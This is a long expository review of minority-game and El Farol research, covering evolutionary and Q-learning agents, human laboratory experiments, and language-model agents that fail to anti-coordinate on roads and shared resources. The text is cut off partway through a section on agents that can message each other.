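In *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, Hod and Nakar found that the split depends on the ratio of the prize for winning to the fine for losing. In simulations of 10,001 agents with d = −4, the agents moved to the extremes when prize and fine were equal. At a ratio of 0.971 they clustered around p = ½, and at 0.992 they formed two humps between ½ and the extremes. With 1,001 agents and a low ratio, fewer agents won per round than if everybody had tossed a coin. The most agents won when the prize was very slightly larger than the fine.

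Nakar and Hod's explanation, in *Temporal oscillations and phase transitions in the evolutionary minority game*, is that extreme agents win and lose about equally often. If a loss takes away more points than a win adds, an agent with a balanced record is sure to fall eventually to the score at which it changes p, whereas an agent that chooses at random may get lucky. In the harshest case, wins add nothing and an agent changes p at its first loss. An agent whose wins and losses strictly alternate then lasts 1.5 rounds on average, while one that wins 49.5 per cent of its rounds at random lasts 1.98.

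Chen and colleagues emphasise how often agents change p. When agents change often, the groups at the two extremes are more often unequal in size. An imbalance costs the extreme agents points, because the larger group tends to lose, while the agents in the middle pay for their own effect on the total. Clustering in the middle wins out when the number of points an agent is willing to lose is below roughly

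(1 − prize-to-fine ratio) × √N

times a constant of order one. If the constant is 1 and the ratio 0.8, the threshold is about 2 points for 101 agents and 20 for 10,001. Agents with d = −4 would therefore split in the small population and cluster in the large one, so a fine larger than the prize is not enough by itself to prevent a split.

In *Comment on "Self-Segregation versus Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game"*, Burgos, Ceva and Perazzo objected that the clustering came mainly from how the agents changed p. Hod and Nakar's agents drew a new p anywhere between 0 and 1, while agents in earlier studies chose one close to the old value. Chen and colleagues' theory fits this objection, since in it small changes in p disturb the balance between the two extremes less.

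### Q-learning with 101 agents

Agents in the evolutionary game have only one number to adjust. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, gave each of 101 agents a table with a row for every possible attendance at a bar, from 0 to 101, and two columns, go and stay home. The current row is last round's attendance, so all the agents read the same row. Every value starts at zero. Agents on the smaller side get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. After each round, an agent updates only the cell it used:

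new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × expected value of the next row)

The 0.1 is the learning rate. The last 0.9 is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The expected value of the next row is the average of its two cells, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one.

An agent usually makes the choice with the higher value but sometimes tries the other:

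probability of going = e^(go/τ) / (e^(go/τ) + e^(stay/τ))

Here "go" and "stay" are the two values in the current row, and τ is the temperature, which sets how random the choices are. If one value is 0.5 higher than the other, the agent makes the lower-valued choice 0.7 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1, 27 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and 49 per cent of the time at τ = 10.

The results depend on the temperature. Coin-flippers would have a volatility of 1, and the lowest possible value is about 0.01.

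| Temperature | Long-run behaviour | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50–51 split in about 30% of runs, repeating cycles in the rest | About 1 |
| Rising to 0.012 | 50–51 split in a growing share of runs | Falls to 0.01 |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | 50–51 split in every run | 0.01 |
| Above 0.24 | The split breaks down | Rises, and exceeds 1 over part of the range |
| Above about 5 | Nearly random choices | About 1 |

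At very low temperatures the agents fall into cycles, because even a tiny difference between an agent's two values decides its choice. When an attendance recurs, most agents repeat what they did before, so the population enters a loop. In one run, attendance eventually repeated every six rounds. If some agent never wins during the loop, its values fade until its choices become random again, and the loop breaks. A loop in which every agent wins at least once reinforces itself, however uneven its splits are. A little more randomness breaks these loops, and the agents reach the 50–51 split fastest at a temperature of about 0.034.

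Too much randomness destroys the split. At a temperature of 0.26, the split formed after about 1,000 rounds and later collapsed. When a few settled agents deviated by chance, others missed their usual wins, which weakened their preferences until they deviated too. At 0.5 the split never formed. Some agents still had strong preferences, which lasted about a hundred times as long as the weak ones. The number who strongly preferred going rarely equalled the number who strongly preferred staying, so attendance was off-centre for long stretches. This added to the random variation from the other agents and made attendance swing more than it would have if every agent had flipped a coin, even though no crowd of agents was using the same strategy.

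### How identical learners end up with different tables

Once the 50–51 split has formed, 50 agents always go after a given attendance, another 50 always stay at home, and the remaining agent decides by coin toss and loses every round. This is one of the equilibria Kets and Voorneveld described.

The tables start out identical, so the agents make their first choices at random. When an agent wins, the value of its choice rises above the other value in that row, so the agent is more likely to repeat the choice when the same attendance returns. This makes its side more crowded for the others, who learn to prefer the opposite side. A settled agent wins half its rounds, and the value of its usual choice levels off at around 5, the solution of v = 0.5 + 0.9v. The last agent never earns anything, so both its values stay close to zero and it keeps choosing at random.

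The arrangement lasts because the last agent keeps choosing at random. If it picked one side for good, the 50 agents already there would lose every round, the values they attach to that side would fall, and they would begin to switch. The last agent has no reason to prefer either side, because the potential of the minority game has a flat top, equally high at 50–51 and 51–50. In El Farol the potential has a sharp peak, and all the customers in Whitehead's model settle on a fixed choice.

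Early on, each row can have a different losing agent. In one run, agent 39 always lost after an attendance of 50, and agent 71 always lost after an attendance of 51. Each could still win in the other's row. Agent 39 happened to win more often in this way, developed a settled preference in both rows, and left agent 71 to lose in both. Later mistakes by settled agents sometimes let the losing agent win a point, but the weak preference that resulted soon faded, and the roles did not change.

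A role here is a fixed response to each attendance. An agent's choices after 50 and after 51 come from separate rows, and the learning rule doesn't require them to match. Unlike Whitehead's permanent customers, an agent can therefore regularly go after one attendance and regularly stay away after the other. The arrangement is efficient but unfair to agent 71.

### How much the result depends on the set-up

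At a temperature of 0.1, the agents reached the even split when they had a low learning rate and a high discount factor. Agents with a high learning rate and a low discount factor did worse than agents that chose by coin flip. The useful range of temperatures stayed almost the same in populations of up to 1,001 agents and for bars with other capacities.

That population is still small compared with a city's traffic, and Zheng and colleagues have no theory to predict what happens in larger ones. The agents have only two choices, all use the same temperature, and always know the exact attendance. Learning also takes many rounds. One run at a temperature of 0.1 needed about 260, equivalent to five years of weekly decisions about going to El Farol, and the main simulations ran for 50,000 rounds before measurement began.

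Agents with less information may never settle. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial intelligence meets minority game*, simulated 5,001 Q-learners whose tables had only two rows, one for each side the agent could have chosen in the previous round. Some agents stayed on one side and won every other round. Others switched sides every round, and those who switched in step with the winning side won every time. For them, the value of switching could reach 10, compared with about 5 for staying.

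The switchers made attendance swing back and forth, and without random exploration these swings did not shrink. Exploration at a rate of 2 per cent gradually turned switchers into stayers, so the swings shrank towards an even split. Sooner or later, the same side won twice in a row. Many of the agents who had stayed on the other side switched after these two losses, and a large burst of swings began. The population then started to converge again, until the next burst.

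In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) attribute these swings to the agents' ignorance of what others did. That is plausible, but the 2018 experiment also used a learning rate of 0.9 instead of 0.1 and 50 times as many agents. No experiment described here changes only what the agents know about others' actions.

The review also covers agents who coordinate without taking on roles. They learn by a modified version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probability of each choice directly instead of estimating its value. Each agent still chooses almost at random, but the agents' choices become slightly negatively correlated. Among 101 agents who each choose either side half the time, a correlation of −0.005 between each pair is enough to halve the volatility.

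### Mixing Q-learners with strategy tables

In *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combined both kinds of learner, putting Q-learners in the same game as agents with two fixed strategies each. All 301 agents saw the last three winning sides.

Q-learners on their own did better than coin-flippers. As Zhang and colleagues replaced more of them with fixed-strategy agents, volatility fell further and was lowest when about 73 per cent of the population, or 220 agents, had fixed strategies. Just above that proportion, volatility jumped. Near the jump, some runs had low volatility and others had high volatility under identical settings. The 73 per cent figure applies to this population size and memory, and Zhang and colleagues could not derive it from theory.

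When fixed-strategy agents are a small share of the population, most Q-learners form two groups of similar size that take opposite sides and rarely change. A third group offsets the fixed-strategy agents and grows as their number rises. When one side has won the last two or three rounds, agents in this group tend to choose it again, like traders who buy whatever has been going up. This makes the winning side more crowded, so the streak usually ends. Long streaks are therefore rarer than they would be under random choice, which helps the population as a whole, but the trend-followers win less often than the other Q-learners.

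Up to the jump, nearly all the fixed-strategy agents also stay frozen on one of their two strategies. With 220 such agents and only eight possible histories, they would be deep in the crowded regime if they played alone. Once there are too few Q-learners to offset them, the fixed-strategy agents start switching again, and the swings return even though all the remaining Q-learners follow trends.

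## How people play

Economists have run anti-coordination games with paid volunteers since the 1980s. The number of people who choose each option usually averages close to its equilibrium value, even when the players cannot talk to one another. Individual players, however, rarely play any equilibrium strategy. People are slow to settle into the kind of fixed roles that reinforcement learners develop, if they do so at all.

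### Market-entry games

In a market-entry game, each player either stays out for a fixed payment or enters a market that pays less the more players enter. It is like the El Farol problem, except that the penalty for crowding grows gradually. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran the first such experiment in 1988. The average number of entrants was very close to the market's capacity, and Kahneman said it looked like magic.

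*The Minority Game Unpacked* (Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner, 2011) reports that later experiments got the same result with different group sizes, entry costs and payments for staying out. In a 2002 experiment by Zwick and Rapoport, however, even total entry did not converge. Payoffs in that experiment did not fall linearly with the number of entrants, and players lost more by departing from equilibrium.

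Until the 2000s, these experiments gave sorting little chance to appear. Some lasted only 20 rounds, and others changed the market's capacity throughout the session. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) kept the game the same for 100 rounds. In it, 54 University of Pittsburgh students played in nine groups of six. Staying out always paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 to a lone entrant and $2 less for each additional entrant, so two entrants got $8.20 each and three got $6.20 each. In a sorted equilibrium, the same two players always enter and the other four always stay out. Players received $5 plus their earnings from four randomly chosen rounds, or about $37 on average.

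Duffy and Hopkins gave the groups three different amounts of information. They measured sorting with an index that is 0 if everybody enters equally often and 0.67 if the same two players make all the entries.

| What players knew | Complete sorting | Average index, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoffs, and not that they were in a game | Close, but not by round 100 | 0.62 |
| The payoff rule and the number of entrants | Not by round 100 | 0.50 |
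| The payoff rule and who entered | From round 54 in one group, from round 85 in another, and only in rounds 63–69 in the third | 0.65 |

Players who knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants ended up less sorted, and earned less over the session, than players who did not know that anybody else was involved. Seeing who had entered helped. Standard learning models do not predict this, because a player's payoff depends only on how many others enter.

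Seeing who entered may matter because it lets players learn that some opponents will not back down. In one group, three players competed for the two places in the market, and between rounds 31 and 40 each averaged only $6.20, the payoff when all three enter. One of them eventually gave up, and from round 54 onwards the same two players entered every round while the others stayed out. Duffy and Hopkins looked for similar contests in the other groups and found no clear case.

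All nine groups averaged between $7.47 and $7.85 a round over the whole session. Players would have averaged $8 by never entering, or in the equilibrium where everybody enters with a probability of 0.22. In the last 50 rounds, the number of entrants in eight of the nine groups varied less than it would have under this random entry. The two groups that sorted completely earned about $8.07 a round in the last ten rounds. Players would have averaged about $8.37 by taking turns as the only entrant, but no group did this.

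### Minority games with nine, five and three players

In *Successful strategies in repeated minority games*, Chmura and Pitz (2006) had groups of nine people at the University of Bonn choose between two roads 100 times. Each person on the less popular road earned a point, which the experimenters later converted into euros. In six groups, players learned only whether they had been in the minority, as in the original minority game. In another six, they also learned how many people had taken each road.

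| | Rounds won per player | Volatility | Players switching roads each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flippers | 36.3% | 1 | 50% |
| People told only whether they had won | 37.4% | 0.85 | 54% |
| People also told the split | 40.8% | 0.48 | 47% |

With nine players, at most four can win, so the highest possible average win rate is 44.4 per cent. People who knew only whether they had won did barely better than if they had flipped coins. Those who also knew how many players had chosen each side closed more than half of the gap between coin-flipping and the best possible result, and the lowest volatility among their groups was 0.2. This information may have helped because it shows losers whether they would have won by switching, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

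People who switched more often tended to earn less. The correlation was negative in 11 of the 12 groups, averaging −0.27 without the split and −0.54 with it. Chmura and Pitz conclude that switching to improve one's payoff does not work on average. The correlation could also arise because people who are losing have more reason to switch.

Devetag and Bottazzi's experiments used groups of five, who played for 100 rounds. Five players choosing at random would produce an average of 1.56 winners a round, out of a maximum of 2. In *Competition and Coordination in Experimental Minority Games* (2007), most conditions produced significantly more winners than random choice would. Showing players what each of the others had chosen did not increase the number of winners, but showing them the results of several past rounds instead of only the latest one seemed to.

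Seeing individual choices sped up sorting in the market-entry game but did not make the minority game more efficient, perhaps because the games have different equilibria. In the market-entry game, once two players always enter, each of the other four would lose money by joining them, whereas a player on the losing side of an evenly split minority game loses nothing by switching sides. Devetag and colleagues report that players in groups of five stuck to one side more often when they could see individual choices, even though the total number of winners was no higher.

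### What players discuss

To find out how people reason in a minority game, Devetag, Pancotto and Brenner replaced individual players with teams and recorded their discussions. Twelve groups, each made up of three teams of three people, played 100 rounds. In each round, every team chose one of two sides and won 0.75 euros if it was alone on its side. In half of the groups, the teams learned only which side had won, and in the other half they saw what each team had chosen.

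If all three teams flipped coins, one team would win in 75 per cent of rounds. Ten of the twelve groups did better than that, and nearly all won more often in the last 25 rounds than in the first 25. Groups that saw every team's choice did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Two people who did not know the purpose of the experiment classified every statement in the transcripts. Their agreement was slightly below the usual standard for such work, so the analysis uses only statements that they classified in the same way. About two thirds of the arguments proposed a choice without giving a reason. The reasons that teams did give were mostly about other teams' behaviour or their own past results:

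| Subject of the argument | Teams told only the winning side | Teams shown every choice |
|---|---|---|
| Other teams' behaviour | 40% | 67% |
| The team's own choices and results | 47% | 18% |

Only about 4 per cent of these arguments were about what other teams might be thinking, but teams that reasoned this way earned more than average. Almost 90 per cent of the suggestions concerned only the next round. Suggestions to choose at random, which is the equilibrium in which all teams use the same strategy, made up 0.6 per cent.

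People avoid randomising even when an experiment makes it easy. In the three-player game in *The Minority of Three-Game*, participants could have their choices made at random, but only about a quarter used this option to pick each side with equal probability. It is therefore unlikely that people were trying to play the random equilibrium but failing to produce random sequences.

### Choosing between two roads

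The economist Reinhard Selten and colleagues used a game that is closer to real traffic, in which one road has a higher capacity than the other. The average number of drivers on each road was close to equilibrium, but the numbers kept fluctuating from round to round. In a version with 200 rounds, the fluctuations did not shrink over time. Telling people the travel times on both roads, instead of only on their own, reduced the fluctuations but did not remove them.

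Chmura and Pitz (2007), in *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour*, report results from a route-choice game in which up to 90 players each chose between a main road and a side road 100 times. In groups of 18, a road with n drivers had a travel time of 6 + 2n if it was the main road and 12 + 3n if it was the side road, and a player earned 40 minus that time. Both roads take 30 when 12 people use the main road and 6 use the side road. The players knew only that the main road was better if both were equally busy. In larger groups, the experimenters adjusted the payoffs so that a third of the players should still take the side road.

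The table compares the results with what would happen if everybody independently took the side road a third of the time.

| Players | Side-road users at equilibrium | Average side-road users | Standard deviation | Standard deviation with independent choices | Players switching each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 5.98 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 27% |
| 36 | 12 | 12.21 | 2.64 | 2.83 | 32% |
| 54 | 18 | 17.98 | 3.24 | 3.46 | 29% |
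| 72 | 24 | 24.20 | 4.54 | 4.00 | 32% |
| 90 | 30 | 30.02 | 5.02 | 4.47 | 29% |

Averages were almost exactly at equilibrium in every group size. Fluctuations were a little smaller than under independent choice in groups of up to 54 and a little larger in the two biggest groups. That could be an early sign of crowding, but the experimenters ran only one session for each size above 18. People switched roads less often than independent choosers, who would switch in 44 per cent of rounds.

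Selten and colleagues found that some people typically switched after a bad result and others after a good one. Chmura and Pitz attribute this to different beliefs about what comes next. A person who expects a crowded road to stay crowded will leave it, while one who expects everyone else to leave will stay. In one study, about 40 per cent of players typically switched after bad results and 20 per cent after good ones. Kets reports that Selten's group could not classify 42 per cent of their players.

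### Strategies written in advance

Watching what people choose does not reveal what they would have done in other circumstances, so for *Strategies and evolution in the minority game*, Linde, Sonnemans and Tuinstra asked participants to write down complete strategies. Between rounds, participants could revise their strategies and test new ones against those others had submitted in the previous round. The strategies differed widely, but the overall results resembled those of players choosing by coin flip.

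The researchers then ran an evolutionary competition among the submitted strategies, and those that survived coordinated much better. This suggests that some of the participants' strategies worked well together, but that people had not found the right mix by revising their own.

Copying successful players can prevent a good mix of strategies from forming, because a strategy that wins by being unusual stops winning when others adopt it. In the El Farol experiments in *Essays on Bounded Rationality and Strategic Behavior in Experimental and Computational Economics*, people played with simulated agents and could see some of their opponents' earlier strategies and payoffs. The people routinely imitated the most successful strategies, and the groups did not converge to an equilibrium with a fixed set of customers.

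### Which learning rule fits people best

A model of these players has to produce steady averages from people who behave differently and keep switching. Reinforcement learning comes closest, but the simple version, with one urn of balls for each option, did not fully match Chmura and Pitz's experiments with nine players. They compared statistics such as the variation in the number of people on each road, the number of switches per round and how strongly players reacted to wins and losses. No starting mix of balls for the two roads reproduced all of them.

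The model worked with two more kinds of ball. A player who draws one kind stays after a win and switches after a loss, and a player who draws the other does the opposite. The urn gains balls of either kind when following that kind earns points. All the simulated players started with identical urns, each containing two balls for switching after a loss and one of every other kind, but they developed different habits as they played. Both reactions were necessary, and fluctuations were largest without the players who switch after a win, because most players lose in each round and many of them then switch together.

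The fit is loose, however. Chmura and Pitz accepted any result within the range of their 12 groups, and the simulated volatility is about 0.93, close to what coin-flipping would produce. Volatility averaged 0.48 among people who knew the split, so they coordinated much better than the model.

People also use information that simple reinforcement leaves out. Duffy and Hopkins found that when players knew only their own payoffs, what they had earned by entering helped predict whether they would enter again. When they knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants, what they would have earned by entering in the rounds they sat out was a better predictor. This hypothetical payoff accounted for how the player's own entry would have changed the payoff, which the standard scoring in the minority game does not.

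The strategy tables of the original minority game, which respond only to past winning sides, fit people's choices less well. Devetag found that in groups of five, players' choices were more closely related to their own past choices than to past results.

These experiments provide little evidence about the large pile-ups in the theory. Most groups had between 3 and 18 players, and in a group of nine, volatility can't exceed 9 even if everybody always moves together. Sessions are also shorter than sorting can take. The Q-learners described earlier needed about 260 rounds to settle in one run, more than any of these groups played. Duffy and Hopkins simulated their learning models for 150 rounds instead of 100 and found little difference, because the models learn more slowly as experience accumulates. It is unclear whether people would also slow down, since the group that sorted first did so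 after a contest that those models leave out.

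## What happens when language-model agents compete

When large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play these games, a program sends the model a prompt each round with the rules and some recent results. The model replies with a choice, often with a few sentences of reasoning. The model does not change during the game, so an agent can adapt only to what its prompt contains.

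A population of language-model agents can be far more uniform than a group of human volunteers. The agents may all be copies of one model, and copies that receive the same prompt have the same probability of giving each possible answer. Copies choose different sides only by chance or because their prompts differ, for example by including each agent's own past choices.

### Copies that have to differ

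Suppose two copies of a model each independently name a city and earn a reward only if the names differ. If the model answers "Paris" half the time, both copies say it in a quarter of games, and they can match on other cities too. The chance of a match is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. With only two options, as in the minority game, two copies match at least half the time.

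Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 models questions like this in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. The twelve topics included cities, colours, months and letters of the alphabet. Some participants could give any valid answer, some earned a bonus for matching a randomly chosen partner's answer, and the rest earned one for giving a different answer from their partner's. Each model answered every question 50 times under each instruction. The table shows how often two answers matched.

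| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models changed their answers in the right direction, but two copies of the same model still matched about 25% of the time, compared with about 4% for two people. Pairing different models removed most of the excess, although such pairs still matched twice as often as people did.

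The models' written reasoning usually contained the right idea, which was to choose something obscure. Copies often matched anyway, probably because they searched for an obscure answer in the same way and found the same one. Most models could list 100 valid answers when asked, and copies that then drew one at random from their lists matched only 12 per cent of the time. Telling a model that it was playing an exact copy of itself lowered the match rate by just two percentage points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made copies match less under all three instructions, so it helped when they needed to differ but hurt when they needed to agree. Even at the highest temperature, the models were worse at differing than people were.

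*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on conventional games with a table of payoffs. Two copies of each model played once without communicating, and each was told that the other player was running the same model. A score of 0 means that the copies earned as much as in the worst symmetric equilibrium, +1 means the best possible joint result, and −1 means the worst. In a game with two options that pays 1 for differing and 0 for matching, copies that choose by coin flip score 0, and copies that differ in only a quarter of games score −0.5.

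Copies generally did well in games that reward making the same choice, but in anti-coordination games, several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored below −0.5, including Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The two commercial models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination games, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash also beat the equilibrium in nearly every type of game.

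Those high scores may depend on how the game was set up. One copy chooses a row of the payoff table and the other a column. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies as having no player number to break the symmetry, but their program queried them as Player 1 and Player 2. If a single cell is best for the pair, both copies can find it and play their own part, even if the parts differ. The researchers chose uneven payoffs to avoid ties, which makes a single best cell more likely. The minority game has no such cell, because no even split is better than another.

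The advantage also weakened in larger groups. The same researchers had two teams of two or three agents share a congested resource. When each agent had two options, only two of the open-weight models clearly beat the equilibrium, and both fell slightly below it when each agent had three options. The researchers did not run the commercial models in these games because of the cost.

### Colliding again and again

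In a repeated game, copies can notice that they have collided and change their choices, but they may all change them in the same way. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the symmetry trap. In one of its tests, two agents have ten steps to collect eight coloured balls. At each step they choose simultaneously, and if they choose the same ball, neither gets it. At a temperature of 0, the agents never finished. Both chose the most obvious ball, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference, because the labels do not indicate which balls belong to whom.

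Two players who each picked one of the remaining balls at random would finish within ten steps about 98 per cent of the time. The task is therefore hard only for players who keep choosing the same ball as each other.

Prompting each agent to predict the other's choice before making its own raised the success rate, but the predictions were right only about 30 per cent of the time when the agents had to choose different balls, compared with more than 90 per cent when they had to choose the same one. An agent predicting its copy is predicting its own reasoning. If it responds to the prediction by choosing a different ball, the copy does the same and the prediction fails, as shared forecasts do in the El Farol problem.

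### One warning and fifty commuters

The largest of these experiments with a repeated game is in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Fifty copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. If n of the N drivers use a road, the journey on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all choose the same road.

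In each agent's prompt, Ezaki and colleagues listed its own roads and travel times over the past five days and told it to consider how others might react to the same information. They then varied a daily message sent to all the agents. The last column of the table converts the average journey time into the mean squared imbalance divided by N, which equals volatility when the imbalance averages zero.

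| Daily message | What the agents did | Average journey | Squared imbalance / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost all switched roads every day | 96 min | 45 |
| Yesterday's travel times | Two thirds switched every day | 71 min | 14 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | Stayed fairly close to an even split | 64 min | 5 |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would see it and switch | About 96% stayed on one road | 95 min | 44 |
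| *For comparison: coin-flippers* | | *60.8 min* | *1* |

None of the four populations did as well as coin-flippers would.

Without a message, the agents overreacted as fast, identical learners do. In one run, they began with a random split of 21 to 29, which then became 29 to 21. The next day, all 29 drivers on the more crowded road switched and only 2 switched the other way, leaving 2 drivers on one road and 48 on the other. From then on, nearly everybody changed roads every day.

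The warning stopped the switching, but the outcome was just as bad. Each agent expected the others to rush to the emptier road, so it stayed where it was. The emptier road therefore stayed empty, and the same warning went out the next day. In one run, agents cited other drivers switching or crowding a road in 89 per cent of the reasons they gave.

This is not an equilibrium, because with 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, anyone on the crowded road could cut a journey of 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The agents saw long journeys in their own records every day, yet none of the ten populations had escaped this pattern by round 100. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average journey only to 86 minutes.

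Warning some of the agents worked better than warning all or none of them. In populations of 20 where the rest saw yesterday's travel times, the average journey was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned and 95 with all 20 warned. About 70 per cent of the agents who saw travel times chose the road that had been less crowded, compared with about 4 per cent of those who got the warning. At those rates, warning roughly 30 per cent of the population would produce an even split, with the warned agents acting as a small anticrowd. The actual splits were less even because agents also changed their behaviour when the two groups mixed.

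Twelve groups of 20 people played the same game, given either the travel times or the tip and the warning, and stayed close to an even split. In 24 mixed groups, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents and 5 people, the people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80. The mixed groups did better on average than agent-only groups, but the agents had most of the remaining delay. If each agent had been driving for a customer, those customers would have done worse than people who chose for themselves.

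The size of the effect depends on the model and the wording of the warning. Claude Haiku and Gemini models shifted in the same direction after the warning but did not converge on one road, and neither did GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning mode on. With one rephrased warning, the average journey took 83 minutes instead of 95.

### Overload in small groups

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) applies the El Farol problem to infrastructure. In each round, agents in groups of three or four decided whether to request one unit of a resource, such as energy or bandwidth, when only one or two units were available. The prompt gave each agent the group size, the capacity, the recent attendance and the goal of maximising its own payoff. Most agents also got a personality, such as cautious, contrarian or optimistic. The study included 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds.

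With four agents and a capacity of 2, groups of larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and groups of smaller models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8 per cent. Mori and Johnson compare both with a lottery in which each agent requests the resource with probability equal to capacity divided by group size, here one half. This lottery overloads the resource in 31.25 per cent of rounds. They conclude that the agents often do worse than chance and that more capable models are more dangerous.

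The lottery is a fair standard for an engineer who wants to prevent overloads, but self-interested players would not follow it under the payoffs in this experiment. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was no overload, or if it stayed out and there was one. Otherwise it lost a point. Unlike staying home in the original bar problem, staying out earned a point only if the others overloaded the resource.

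Suppose that all four agents make a request with the same probability p. For each agent:

- a request wins if at most one of the other three makes one, which has a probability of (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)²
- staying out wins only if all three of the others make a request, which has a probability of p³

The two are equal when p is about 0.65, which is the equilibrium in which all agents behave alike. At this p, at least three of the four agents make a request in about 57 per cent of rounds, given by 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴.

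| Four agents, capacity 2 | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Lottery that matches capacity | 31% |
| Smaller models | 54% |
| Self-interested players who randomise | 57% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

The smaller models therefore overloaded the resource slightly less often than self-interested randomisers would. Self-interest accounts for about 26 points of the 41-percentage-point gap between the larger models and the lottery. The other 16 or so could come from agents reasoning alike, which is Mori and Johnson's explanation, but the payoffs also allow equilibria with more overloads. For example, if three agents always make a request and the fourth never does, the resource is overloaded in every round. The three lose each time, but none would gain by staying out, because the resource would then not be overloaded and staying out would also lose.

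Mori and Johnson acknowledge that producing the most winners and avoiding overload are different goals. They calculate that with three agents and a capacity of 1, the most agents win on average when each requests the resource with probability one half. This overloads the resource in 50 per cent of rounds, compared with 25.9 per cent under their lottery.

The comparison between larger and smaller models is also weak because the runs differed in the agents' personalities and in how the experimenters added randomness. In some runs they flipped 15 per cent of the agents' decisions, and in others they relied on temperature. Mori and Johnson say they cannot separate these effects from model size, and they report no confidence intervals.

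Some of their figures also conflict. With four agents and a capacity of 2, an overload takes at least three requests, so if 72.5 per cent of rounds are overloaded, the average agent contributes to an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But the paper puts 19 of the 20 agents from its four-agent runs with large models into a cluster of 42 agents that contributed to an overload in 21 per cent of rounds on average. The cluster's average would have to be higher than that even if its other 23 members never contributed to an overload, so the two figures can't describe the same runs.

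Personality had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of 1, overloads occurred in 25 per cent of rounds when all the agents were cautious and 89 per cent when they were all optimists. The rate was 81 per cent for agents told to follow trends and 70 per cent for contrarians. Self-interested agents that randomised their choices would reach 50 per cent. A population's behaviour can therefore depend heavily on one or two sentences that a developer puts in every agent's prompt.

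### Seven very small models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied models small enough to run on a device without an internet connection. In the main experiment, seven agents running GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models of 124 million to 410 million parameters competed for a resource with a capacity between 1 and 6.

These models didn't read the rules or reason about the game. Each received a list of recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigned a probability to each digit that could come next. A separate program, which knew the capacity C, added up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum was the model's forecast that there would be room. The agent then made a request with probability

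p × forecast + (1 − p) × (1 − forecast)

An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. This p works much as it does in the evolutionary minority game. In the main experiment, the seven agents started with values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Johnson compared five kinds of population. When capacity C was less than about half the number of agents N, the simplest population, in which every agent made requests at random with probability C/N, had the lowest overload. When capacity was higher, populations with different models and adjustable values of p did best, with almost no overloads. The crossover was near C/N = 0.5 in groups of 7, 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that a designer can tell from this ratio alone, before deployment, whether more sophisticated agents will help or harm.

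The set-up favours the simple population when the resource is scarce, because its agents have the right probability built in, while the other agents never learn the capacity. Differences in p among the agents also cause overloads by themselves. If the forecast is that there will probably be no room, agents with a high p hold back, but those with a low p go against it and make requests together.

With a capacity of 1, the most elaborate population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Self-interested agents who randomise under the same payoffs would do so in about 37 per cent, so self-interest explains much less of the overloading here than in the groups of four. The agents who followed their forecasts won 84 per cent of rounds in this population, but mostly by staying out while the others overloaded the resource. They can have won at most 8.5 per cent of rounds by getting the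 resource, because all the other rounds were overloaded.

In the most elaborate population, Johnson also added a rule that moved agents between groups, which Johnson calls tribes, according to their loyalty and their values of p. The agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own, which limited how many could move together. Johnson represents the resulting swings by the sum of the squared group sizes, which is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 49 if all seven move as one. Grouping reduced overloads when the resource was scarce and increased them when it was plentiful. Johnson says that it is an open question whether such agents would form groups without the rule.

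### Agents that can talk

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) let agents communicate, which they could not do in the games so far. It placed 20 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay, send a message to nearby agents and write itself a note for the next step. The bar became uncomfortable when at least 12 agents were inside, and only those inside could tell.

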